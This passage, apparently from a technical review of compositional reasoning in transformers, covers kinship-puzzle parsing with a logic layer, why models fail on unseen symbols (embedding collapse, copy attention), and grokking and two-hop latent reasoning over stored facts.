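The crowd-written CLUTRR stories are much harder to read. For every two people named near each other, Qwen2.5-7B had to complete a phrase such as "Gregorio is Natasha's" with one of the twenty relations or "unknown". It got 88.6% of the stated relations right. If the errors are independent, it would read every fact correctly in 78% of level-2 puzzles but only 30% of level-10 puzzles.

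It also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story does not relate. These false facts are damaging because they combine with true ones to produce more false facts, and other evidence cannot turn a bit off once it is on. The layer got 34.6% of the test stories right, hardly more than the language model alone.

A better version replaces bits with penalties. Each relation that the model reads gets a penalty of −log p, where p is the model's probability for it. The penalties of the facts in a chain add up, and the chain with the lowest total decides the answer. Suppose the true chain has three facts with probabilities of 0.9, and the model has also invented a direct link with a probability of 0.5. The true chain totals 0.32 and the invented link 0.69, so the true chain decides the answer. With ten facts at 0.9, the true chain would total 1.05, and the invented link would decide the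 answer instead. Even so, switching from bits to penalties gained more at level 10 (32 points) than over all levels together (22 points), probably because a long story gives a false fact more true ones to combine with.

In the best version, a trained map with about 75,000 weights replaces the model's choice of words. It converts the model's internal state into the twenty relations or "nothing stated". Mohsenvand first fitted it to the model's own readings, then trained it on the puzzle answers without labelling any facts.

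| Build | Trained on levels 2 to 4 | Trained on levels 2 and 3 | Level 10, trained on levels 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, step by step | 33.3% | 38.0% | 30% |
| Layer with bits | 34.6% | 36.9% | 19% |
| Layer with costs | 56.5% | 60.6% | 51% |
| Layer with costs and trained map | 64.6% | 66.6% | 56% |
| Layer with the true graph | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100% |

After training on answers, the map gives better answers but identifies only 77% to 79% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% before. This training rewards any reading that leads to the right answer, and the map came to use relation words that no story states as its own codes, which the rules then turn into correct answers. Similarly, in the 2020 experiments, the backward models gave right answers after invalid proofs.

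The reading errors also affect the rules. When the layer learned its table from the language model's readings instead of the graphs, it had 74 to 81 rules, and in three of six runs it missed some of the 62 true ones. This may partly explain why the version with costs got only 79% right even on stories the model had read without error.

Correct rules alone would not close the gap. Mohsenvand cites a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the stories and a logic solver applies rules written by experts, and it gets 67.7% right on the same test. The layer gets 99.1% when it is given the graph. Most of the system's errors come from misreading the stories, but some come from the benchmark, because even a perfect reader would be marked wrong on a story whose paraphrase contradicts the answer key, like the one about Henry and Wayne.

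## Symbols that never occurred in training

The networks that work on pairs of people never receive names, so a new name cannot affect them. A transformer that reads text has to learn a vector for each name, and in the kinship test on named people, every name had appeared in training. If a name is new, the model has had no chance to learn a useful vector for it, and every fact about the person is also unseen.

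Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied this extreme case in *To See the Unseen*, using logic problems instead of family stories. They found two reasons why transformers fail on new symbols and a combination of changes that overcomes both.

### Logic problems with new symbols

A symbol such as A stands for a statement that is either true or false. Each problem gives rules, such as "If A and B then C"; facts, such as "B", which means that B is true; and a query, such as "C?". The answer is yes if the rules and facts together imply the query.

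The model writes out its solution by forward chaining before it answers. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all known to be true, adds the rule's conclusion to the list of facts, and repeats this until it has proved the query or no rule yields anything new. Suppose the rules are "If A and B then C" and "If B then A", the only fact is B, and the query is C. The second rule gives A, and the first rule then gives C, so the answer is yes. For rules of this form, the procedure always finds the right answer. It works the same way whatever the symbols are, so the model only has to tell them apart.

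Lazić and colleagues trained 10-block transformers with 60 to 75 million weights from scratch. Each problem had 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules, and half of the queries were true. They generated new problems throughout training, about 12.8 million in all. They trained the models to predict only the solution and the answer, because also training them to predict the randomly generated questions had made them worse in early runs.

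Every symbol was a single token. The researchers drew the symbols for each problem at random from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, depending on the model. The vocabulary contained another 100 tokens that never occurred in training. After training, the researchers tested each model on 2,048 problems in three versions: with only familiar symbols, with an unseen token as the query symbol, and with unseen tokens for all symbols.

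All the models did well on familiar symbols. The standard transformer failed on the other two versions, no matter how many symbols it had trained on.

### Why the model does not write a new symbol

The written solutions show where the errors begin. In one example, the symbols are English adjectives, the fact is "enchanting", and a rule leads from "enchanting" to a new symbol, which is also the query. The model replaced the new symbol with "perfect" when it copied the rule, so it derived the wrong fact and answered "no". It also often left out new symbols when listing the facts. Most errors were a "no" where the answer was "yes", because the chain of deductions broke before it reached the query.

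The model has learned not to produce a token that was never the correct next word during training, even if the prompt contains it, as with the missing people in the original kinship split.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, analysed this difficulty in its simplest form, where the network must output the same symbol it receives. The network trains on A, B and C and is then tested on D. Training on A strengthens the weights that map A's embedding to itself, and likewise for B and C. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so these changes hardly affect D. Larger embeddings usually help, but they make this task harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single attention layer and very large embeddings, the error on D does not start to fall at the beginning of training.

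The remedy is one extra trainable number, b, in each attention head. The head then adds b times the embedding of whichever token it attends to. Every token shares the same b, so increasing b to help the network copy A helps it copy D by the same amount.

Lazić and colleagues used a related design, which they call copy attention. Instead of the values v_j, a copy head adds up the original embeddings e_j of the input tokens:

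z_i = Σ_j α_ij e_j

apart from a scaling factor. The network adds z_i to its output just before it scores the vocabulary. If the head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the output moves towards that token's vector, and the token's probability rises. The copy heads are separate from the ordinary ones and skip the feedforward networks, so the model can copy in one place and generate text in the usual way in another.

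### Why new symbols become alike

Copying would be enough if a problem contained only one new symbol. With several, the model must also tell them apart. Lazić and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens absent from training collapse, becoming nearly identical.

Their models have tied embeddings, so the same vector serves as a token's embedding and its unembedding. The collapse starts on the output side. Take two tokens i and j that are never the correct output, with unembeddings W_i and W_j. After one step of gradient descent (the basic training method, which moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error), the new unembeddings W_i′ and W_j′ satisfy

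‖W_i′ − W_j′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + η r² p) ‖W_i − W_j‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula limits how far apart the two unembeddings can be after the step. The other symbols are:

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step;
- λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero;
- r is the greatest possible length of the vector that the network compares with the unembeddings;
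- p is the highest probability that the model gives to token i or token j on any training example.

The distance shrinks whenever r²p is smaller than λ. Many transformers apply layer normalisation to their final vectors, which keeps r fixed, and p approaches zero as the model learns that these tokens never occur. So the condition eventually holds for any such model that fits its data well.

For example, let λ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and r²p = 0.02. The factor is 1 − 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.9992. One step barely changes the distance, but after 5,000 steps it is at most 0.9992⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, of its initial value.

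Weight decay shrinks the unembedding of an unused token slightly at every training step. The loss gradient also pushes it away from the vectors the network produces, in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the token. Decay alone would not change the angles between the unembeddings of unused tokens. But the push is nearly the same for all of them, so it gradually replaces what was distinctive about each one with a component they share.

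The formula is cautious because it allows for the push driving the two vectors apart. The equation in the proof supports a stronger conclusion. If one unused token scores higher than another on some training example, the push lowers its score more, which brings the two vectors closer together. For small steps, the factor is therefore at most 1 − λη, or 0.999 in the example, whatever the value of p.

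The proof covers plain gradient descent, but most transformers, including these, are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Lazić and colleagues therefore measured the collapse directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The vectors for the 100 unused tokens were much more similar to one another than those for the trained tokens, especially in models with final layer normalisation. Stronger weight decay made the collapse worse, but the collapse appeared even without weight decay, as expected if the shared push also matters.

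### Resetting and freezing the vectors

Before anyone had described the collapse as a cause, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found in *Dual Process Learning* that transformers can handle new tokens early in training and then lose the ability. They replaced the noun and the adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors and tested whether the two could still be told apart from the internal states of BERT models. Position in the sentence is enough to distinguish them, as it is for a human reading "the gluck is wug". Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

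A small artificial task showed the same rise and fall. The model read a short sequence of a noun, an adjective and a linking word, used their order to tell which was which, and wrote them back in a set pattern. About 10% of the 10,000 words could be either a noun or an adjective, a detail that bears on the kinship puzzles. When every word had a fixed class, memorising the classes was enough, and the models never learned to use the order.

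Anand and colleagues preserved the ability with active forgetting, a method that other researchers had introduced to help models adapt to new languages. They replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 training steps. The models then handled new tokens almost perfectly but could no longer store anything in the embeddings, which is a serious drawback for a language model. In a second version, temporary forgetting, the resets stopped after an initial period. On the small task, the models then memorised common words and used the order for rare and new ones.

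The researchers also tried the idea on a pretrained GPT-2. During 2,000 further training steps on Wikipedia text, they replaced about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restored the original embeddings after each step. After this training, GPT-2 did much better on simple syllogisms with a random vector as the subject, while ordinary further training left its accuracy low.

Anand and colleagues attribute the benefit of resetting to the loss of stored information, which forces the network to rely on the context. The collapse suggests that resetting also helps by making vectors that have drifted together distinct again. Lazić and colleagues tested resetting on their logic problems, and also tested the simpler option of freezing all the embeddings at their random starting values. Frozen vectors cannot collapse, and a new token's vector looks like any other to the network.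 The CLUTRR paper had done something similar with placeholders in 2019. The table gives the results for problems with new symbols.

| Embeddings during training | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails | Succeeds with one new symbol after training on 9,600 symbols, fails when all are new |
| Frozen | Succeeds | Succeeds, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
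| Reset every 100 steps | Succeeds after training on enough symbols | Succeeds, and needs fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Succeeds, except after training on only 150 symbols |

In the first row, copy attention solves only the problems with a single new symbol, even with 9,600 training symbols. The collapse predicts this. If copying a new symbol gives it a score of 30, another new symbol whose vector has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99 scores 29.7, and softmax splits the probability between them about 57 to 43. At a similarity of 0.9, the second symbol scores 27 and the first gets 95% of the probability.

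The last row complicates the explanation, because the unused vectors collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a similarity of about 0.9, but the model with copy attention still solved the problems. Lazić and colleagues suggest that its attention is sharp enough to tell the symbols apart. So a model can still solve the problems after a partial collapse if it has already learned to copy precisely, and the resets probably help partly by teaching it to do so, as Anand and colleagues proposed.

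No one has yet explained why freezing or resetting only the vectors of the logic symbols worked less well than doing so for the whole vocabulary, even though the other tokens, such as "If" and "then", never change their role.

Frozen embeddings are a poor choice for general language models. When Lazić and colleagues trained transformers with 4 to 16 blocks on web text, freezing made them considerably worse at predicting the next word. Copy attention made them slightly better.

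### How many symbols training needs

The number of training symbols also affected how long models could copy a new symbol. With copy attention and ordinary training, the models trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all learned early on to copy a single new symbol, but only the model trained on 9,600 kept this ability.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proved a result that makes the role of variety exact, for tasks where the answer is a number instead of a symbol. In one such task the network has to output +1 for two identical symbols, such as AA, and −1 for two different ones, such as AB. The test uses symbols that never occurred in training. For a wide transformer with one layer, in which only the final weights train, the error on new symbols is, with high probability, at most

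C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is roughly the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The variety ρ is one divided by the probability that the most common symbol occurs in an example. If a logic problem uses 20 symbols drawn evenly from 9,600, each symbol occurs in one problem out of 480, so ρ is 480. If the 20 symbols are drawn from 150, ρ is 7.5. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so more problems about the same symbols cannot make up for too few symbols in training.

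This result depends on attention. An attention head compares the tokens of one input with each other, and AA differs from AB in the same way that CC differs from CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a plain feedforward network, which lacks this comparison, fails on new symbols no matter how much training data it gets.

More recently, Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, showed that ρ leaves something out. They studied tasks with fixed labels, in which the network never has to write a new symbol, and looked at accidental overlaps, where two training examples happen to share a symbol. If each example uses two symbols from a set of m, two examples overlap with probability

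(4m − 6) / (m(m − 1))

This is about 19% for twenty symbols and 1.5% for 272. Besides the rate, the spread of overlaps across examples also matters. Of two training sets with the same ρ and the same number of overlaps, one can lead to better results on new symbols because its overlaps are less concentrated in a few examples.

Under this theory, more names help a network learn that names are interchangeable, provided that training mixes them well. This is the opposite of Gontier and colleagues' conjecture that 272 names might be too many. The named kinship stories probably did not mix the names well, since they seem to have come from only a few families.

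### Unused tokens in released models

Collapse also occurs in models that people use. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models have tied embeddings and 99 tokens that their developers left unused so that others can give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the vectors of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens in the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Numbers per token | Mean similarity, unused tokens | Mean similarity, ordinary tokens |
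|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike in every model, but the effect is much weaker in the larger models. The base models, which had no instruction training, show the same pattern, with similarities from 0.79 down to 0.29, so the collapse happens during pretraining.

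To see whether the collapse matters in practice, the researchers trained the 1B model further on logic problems with 80 symbols. The model reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The collapse may explain the difference, but the model had also already processed adjectives and letters in a great deal of text, where letters often serve as variable names. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before the extra training would have distinguished between the two explanations.

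The shared direction had already helped researchers find defective tokens. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, often learns its vocabulary from different text than the model does, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training and can make it produce nonsense. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, reasoned that these tokens all receive similar updates and should end up with similar unembeddings. They averaged the unembeddings of some tokens known to be unused, looked for other tokens close to that average, and tested those candidates with prompts that would lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed, meaning that the model gave the token it should have repeated a probability below 1%.

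In models with separate embeddings and unembeddings, an unused token never appears in the input, so its embedding gets no gradient and weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 291 open-weight models for tokens that ordinary text can trigger and whose embeddings are shorter than 10⁻⁶. They found some in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with tied ones. In OLMoE-1B-7B, 250 of the 251 shrunken embeddings had a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which fits its training schedule. Liu and colleagues report that transformers still train stably on such tokens because attention brings in vectors of normal length from earlier words. But those vectors describe the context, and an embedding this small presumably carries almost no information about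 which token it belongs to.

### Familiar names in unseen facts

The collapse cannot explain the failure on the named kinship puzzles. The formula applies to tokens that are never the correct output, and in that test every name had been a correct output many times, because the models learned to predict the stories as well as the answers. The formula does apply to the original kinship split, where most of the people at the untrained levels were missing from the training data. Two missing people in one story would have had nearly the same vector, so the model, which could not name them, may also have been unable to tell them apart.

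Tokens that occur rarely fall between the two cases. *TIDE* (2026) describes how such tokens can keep short, noisy embeddings, which makes the network's internal states for two of them hard to distinguish when the surrounding words are similar. Its examples include years such as 1847 and 1849, and the painkillers ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The fixed kinship sentences put all names into the same few patterns, so the contexts are similar. But the names were probably not rare in training, so this effect is an unlikely cause.

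Trouble with copying is more plausible, because the small models of 2020 made many errors even when the prompt contained the answer. The word they had to copy was one of twenty familiar relations, so training would not have taught them to avoid it. But they had to learn copying through ordinary heads, and a network with a few million weights, trained on 300,000 stories, may never have learned it in a form that works for every combination. Pretraining may also help here. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2 learned one of their symbol tasks better than the same network with random weights, and that some of its heads had already developed something like the researchers' own built-in matching of identical tokens. That would fit T5's much better results on kinship puzzles.

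The number of symbols does not seem to be an obstacle by itself. Lazić and colleagues' models did well on familiar symbols even when there were 9,600 of them. That many symbols allow about 440 billion possible rules with two conditions, and a model could have seen at most about 500 million rules of any kind in training. Nearly every two-condition rule in the test was therefore new, although its symbols were familiar. The space of 1.5 million possible kinship facts that Gontier and colleagues blamed is far smaller, and a far larger share of it occurred in training.

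These models had more than twenty times as many weights as the small kinship model and about forty times as many training problems, so their size or the amount of data could explain their success. Each logic problem also drew its symbols afresh, so the models had nothing to memorise about any pair of symbols. This resembles the untried kinship experiment with a new family for every story. It also fits the finding by Anand and colleagues that models learn to use the context only if memorising is not enough, since memorising was probably almost enough in the named puzzles.

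Lazić and colleagues also ran a small experiment with new symbols built from tokens seen in training, so no vector could collapse. Each symbol was a string of lowercase letters with one token per letter, and the researchers held out half of the strings for testing. Models trained on symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters did well on new strings of those lengths, which is a form of systematic generalisation, but they did worse on strings one letter longer. The models trained on the shortest symbols tended to cut longer ones off at the length used in training, and the models trained on up to four or five letters lost accuracy when two symbols began with the same letters. Large models often split first names into several tokens, so a model could confuse two people whose names start alike even if it has learned every token well.

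## Two-hop questions over facts stored in the weights

The kinship and logic models had every fact they needed in the prompt. In contrast, a model asked "Who is the husband of the author of 'A Room of One's Own'?" has to recall two facts from its weights, who wrote the book and who her husband is. This is a two-hop question, and Virginia Woolf, who is not named in it, is the bridge entity. In the experiments below, the model has to answer without first writing down the bridge entity.

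The rule that joins the two facts is simpler than a kinship rule. If Natasha's brother is Gregorio and Gregorio's boss is Wayne, then Natasha's brother's boss is Wayne. The answer is an entity, which one finds by following one link and then another, so there is no table of relation pairs to learn. With h for the first entity, b for the bridge entity and t for the answer, the rule is

(h, r₁) → b and (b, r₂) → t give (h, r₁, r₂) → t

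A model cannot recall a fact that was not in its training data, so a fair test must use only facts that were. In the terms used for the kinship experiments, the fact overlap is 100% and only the proof steps are new.

### Random facts, alone and in combination

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a world of meaningless facts to test transformers on two-hop questions. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, and each of those leads to a random entity, which makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 facts. Every fact leads to an entity with 20 facts, so there are 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop questions. Because the links are random, knowing other facts about an entity doesn't help a model guess a missing one.

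Wang and colleagues then divided the 40,000 facts into two groups. The 38,000 combined facts appear in training both alone and inside two-hop examples, while the 2,000 isolated facts appear only alone. An entity has on average 19 combined facts and one isolated fact, so about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 two-hop questions use only combined facts. In the main experiment, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop examples for every combined fact, or 273,600 in all, which is 38% of those questions.

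One part of the test used two-hop questions about combined facts that the researchers had left out of training. The other part used questions that join two isolated facts. The world contains only about 2,000 isolated facts.

### Accuracy that arrives late

The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers (also called blocks) and 768 numbers per token. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of the training examples correctly, but never more than 9.2% of the new questions about combined facts. Most training runs would stop there, but Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking, a name from 2022 work on small algorithmic tasks.

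On questions made of two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

The speed of the improvement depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to the facts they combine. With 18 examples per fact, about 95% of all possible examples, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities and held the ratio at 9, the gap between fitting the training data and answering new questions stayed about the same, as did the failure on isolated facts. Larger networks improved in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Splitting each entity's name into two tokens, like a first name and a surname, only delayed the improvement.

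Ordinary question collections have much lower ratios than these. In *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci started with a set of Wikipedia questions that had a ratio of about 0.5 and added facts and questions until it reached 6.25. Their model then learned to answer new questions about combined facts, but still not about pairs of isolated ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that with general web text, the ability only begins to appear in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens.

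Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much two competing solutions must store. A network that memorises has to store the 40,000 facts and the 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items. A network that chains facts has to store each fact at most twice, or at most 80,000 items. Memorising comes first because each answer can be learned separately. Weight decay then gradually shifts the network towards the solution that stores less. Consistent with this account, the improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio, which adds many items for a network that memorises but hardly any for one that chains facts.

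The long delay before grokking may have more to do with scarce examples than with learning a new method. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that use the same weights at several depths, and found that they answer questions that combine facts by the same internal route before and after grokking. Further training adds more facts to that route. When the isolated facts also appeared in two-hop training examples, as both the first and the second hop, the models used the route for them within 300,000 steps, compared with more than a million otherwise.

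### Why each fact needs two copies

To see how the successful model works, Wang and colleagues read its internal states with the logit lens, a method that treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final output and compares it with the unembeddings. For "Natasha, brother, boss", the vector at "brother" resembled the unembedding of Gregorio, the bridge entity, by the fifth layer. They also replaced individual vectors with ones from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. The vector at "brother" had little influence on the answer before grokking but a strong influence afterwards, when the model had begun to use the bridge entity.

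The first five layers therefore look up Natasha's brother, and the last three look up Gregorio's boss. A transformer runs its layers once, from bottom to top, so the upper layers cannot look up a fact stored in the lower ones. To use a fact for both lookups, the model must store one copy in the lower layers and another in the upper ones. A second copy of an isolated fact never lowers the training loss, because no training example uses that fact for the second lookup.

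A second task supports this account. The model had to compare two entities, for example by saying which is older, after seeing each one's age only as a separate fact. It again improved late in training, but this time it also succeeded on isolated facts. A comparison needs both ages at the same depth, and the network looks them up in parallel in its lower layers, so it needs only one stored copy of each.

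Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether networks store a second copy of the facts by estimating how many bits they store. In the world of 2,000 entities, each answer takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. One copy of all the facts then takes 440,000 bits and two copies take 880,000, while memorising the answers to all 800,000 questions takes 8.8 million. Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about two bits of such facts per weight, so the size at which a network starts to fail indicates how much it has to store. Johnston and colleagues trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million weights on up to 250,000 invented people, and the two-copy formula fitted the results best.

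Models that wrote out the bridge entity before answering needed to store roughly one copy of each fact. The written name becomes part of the input, so the lower layers can look up facts about it as they would for any other name.

The method is indirect, and the measured capacity for single facts was nearer 1.6 bits than two. Johnston and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal states. The probes recovered the bridge entity no better from models that chained facts than from models that memorised. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that they could identify the bridge entity from their model's internal states in 92% of cases even while the model was still memorising and could not answer new questions. Being able to read the bridge entity from a model's internal states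 is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

Placing copies of the facts in the right layers is not enough for a model to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). If only the order of storage mattered, they reasoned, about half of all fact pairs would be in a workable order by chance, and two-hop accuracy would be around 50%. They then trained a language model in stages, so that facts needed for the first lookup went into earlier layers than facts needed for the second. The model still failed to combine invented facts. The upper layers evidently need to store the second fact in a form that the model can retrieve using the bridge entity (the answer to the first lookup) as the lower layers represent it.

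### Four kinds of question

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs, so a score of zero could mean that the model failed on the first fact, the second or both. Ye and colleagues separated these cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same and studied the cause more closely. The network and data were almost the same as in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, with eight layers and 7.2 two-hop examples per combined fact, but training ran for 3.5 million steps.

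| First fact | Second fact | Questions in the world | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | about 722,000 | about 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | about 38,000 | over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | about 38,000 | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 2,000 | almost 0% |

The second row improved later than the first. The two bottom rows never improved, although the model could state every isolated fact when asked for it alone. So the model can use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second.

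### Exchanging one Gregorio for another

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the model has one representation of an entity or several, depending on how it reached that entity. Suppose Gregorio is the brother of both Natasha and Florence. While the model processes "Natasha, brother, boss", the researchers replace its fifth-layer vector at "brother" with the one from "Florence, brother". If both vectors represent Gregorio in the same way, the model should still answer "Wayne", Gregorio's boss.

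Early in training, the answer might already be present at the position of the second relation, which would make the exchange look successful for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore also replaced the vector for "boss" with one from a question with a different answer. As a further control, they replaced the bridge vector with random noise. Accuracy fell, so the model does depend on that vector.

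Early in training, the exchange mostly failed. The vector for Gregorio depended on whose brother he was. Later, the exchange began to work with vectors from combined facts, as accuracy rose on new questions about those facts. Later still, it worked with vectors from isolated facts, and then the model also learned to answer questions that start from isolated facts. This fits the two upper rows of the table. Once "Florence's brother" yields the same vector for Gregorio as "Natasha's brother", the upper layers can continue from either.

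Ye and colleagues saw the same convergence by measuring cosine similarity between the vectors of one bridge entity in different questions. They also explain why a fact learned on its own can transfer to the first hop of a two-hop question. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so its state at "brother" is the same whether the question ends there or continues to "boss". Training on the single fact therefore shapes the same vector that the two-hop question will use. English often puts the second relation first, as in "the boss of Natasha's brother", and then the single-fact and two-hop questions begin differently.

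The convergence is easily disrupted. When Ye and colleagues made 20% of the facts isolated, the vectors from isolated facts still joined the others. At 50% and 70% they did not, and the model could no longer answer two-hop questions that started from an isolated fact. It also failed on these questions when the combined facts never appeared alone. Johnston and colleagues held out seven kinds of component from the two-hop training questions, and their networks never succeeded when the first fact was held out. These networks were small and close to the limit of what they could store, which may have prevented this slow process.

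### What the upper layers learned

The failures in the two lower rows of the table must arise after the bridge entity has formed. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on single facts prepares the upper layers for the wrong task. Given "Gregorio, boss" alone, the model retrieves Wayne by the fifth layer, so the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Wayne into the word "Wayne". In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Gregorio and "boss" as internal vectors and have to retrieve Wayne from them.

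One test of this used a linear probe. For single facts, one matrix was fitted to predict the network's final vector at the relation's position from the vector at that position after a given layer. On facts held out from the fitting, the prediction from the fifth layer was almost perfect. A single matrix transforms every vector in the same way, so it can convert an answer into the output format but cannot look up thousands of unrelated facts. On two-hop questions, the prediction from the fifth layer was much worse. This result is less informative because the matrix reads only the second relation's position, while the bridge entity is still at the first relation's position.

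Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence by blocking attention in three adjacent layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation's position to the entity ruined accuracy in the lower layers but hardly affected it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the first. Accuracy survived a block in the lower layers but fell nearly to zero when the block covered layers 6 to 8.

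The split between lower and upper layers also appears in larger networks. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that the second lookup begins to read the bridge entity in the middle layers of released models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers directly on the isolated facts they seemed to lack. They first collected the fully trained model's fifth-layer vectors for every bridge entity and every second relation in the training questions. For each isolated fact, such as that Gregorio's boss is Wayne, they fed the vectors for Gregorio and "boss" into layer 6 and trained only layers 6 to 8 to answer "Wayne". They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities. After 7,750 steps, which took less than an hour compared with 263 hours for the original training, accuracy had risen substantially on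 both kinds of question that end with an isolated fact.

This procedure shows the model no two-hop question about an isolated fact, but it does present each isolated fact in exactly the form a second lookup would need, so the model did not work out for itself how to reuse what it knew. The experiment shows that the upper layers lacked the facts for the second lookup. The lower layers already delivered a usable bridge entity, and the two parts worked together once the upper layers held those facts. Other remedies change the architecture, for example by sending the input through the same layers twice.

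### Practice in the second position

If this explanation is right, a model should fail on any fact it has not been trained to use as a second hop, however often that fact appears elsewhere in training. Ye and colleagues tested this by choosing some facts and removing every training question that used them as the second hop, while keeping the questions that used them as the first. The model failed on new questions that used those facts as the second hop, and its accuracy on all other questions stayed the same. Adding the individual facts to the training data did not help.

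How often a fact is a second hop in training also matters. Ye and colleagues stopped training partway through the improvement, grouped facts by this frequency, and found that the model was more accurate on new questions ending with facts that had been second hops more often. At a ratio of 7.2, each combined fact is a second hop about seven times on average, but some much less often than others.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports a similar dependence on evidence for a two-hop task with 50 entities. A training set can show that "Natasha's brother" and "Florence's brother" are interchangeable if both lead to the same answers when followed by the same relations. One such match was rarely enough, and questions with little evidence remained hard even though nobody had deliberately excluded them.

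The requirement is stricter for longer chains. In a three-hop version with 1,000 entities, Ye and colleagues' model could use an isolated fact in the first position but failed if the second or third fact was isolated. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on two, three and four hops and found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grows linearly.

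### Good representations, failed combinations

Gontier and colleagues conjecture that too many possible facts lead to poor entity representations, which in turn cause failure on unseen facts. The two-hop studies measure entity representations directly. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, there are 2,000 × 200 × 2,000 = 800 million possible facts, about 540 times as many as in the kinship puzzles with 272 names.

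Good entity representations still form in this world. The vector for Gregorio becomes nearly independent of how the model reached him, and the model can use it when applying other facts. Zhang and colleagues also found that entities with similar connections to others acquire similar vectors, so the vectors reflect the facts the entities take part in. Yet the model fails every question that ends with an isolated fact. The last step of the conjecture does not hold for stored facts, because a model can represent an entity well and still be unable to use a fact about it in a new combination.

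The experiments do support a weaker claim. The model cannot answer new questions as long as its vectors for the same entity differ from question to question, and Ye and colleagues conclude that a consistent representation is necessary but not sufficient for success. In a larger network with the design of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the entity vectors became consistent early, but answers to new questions improved only later, as the network learned the second lookup.

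None of this explains why the kinship models failed, because kinship puzzles state their facts in the prompt and the network does not need copies of them in its upper layers. The need for practice in the right role could still carry over. The models have to apply the puzzles' composition rules to relations inferred in an earlier step as well as to relations stated in the story, and long chains give much more practice with inferred relations than short ones do.

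### Facts in the weights against facts in the prompt

Stored facts can be easier to combine than facts in the prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, using transitive inference, a task that psychologists give to people and monkeys. The learner sees seven items with a hidden order, A above B above C and so on to G, and learns only how neighbours compare. The learner must then compare items further apart, such as B and E.

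Geerts and colleagues trained a small transformer with two attention layers on pictures of handwritten characters. In the first version, the order of the characters never changed, so the network could store it in its weights. They trained it only on neighbouring pairs, but it answered above chance at every distance and did better the further apart the characters were, as people and animals do.

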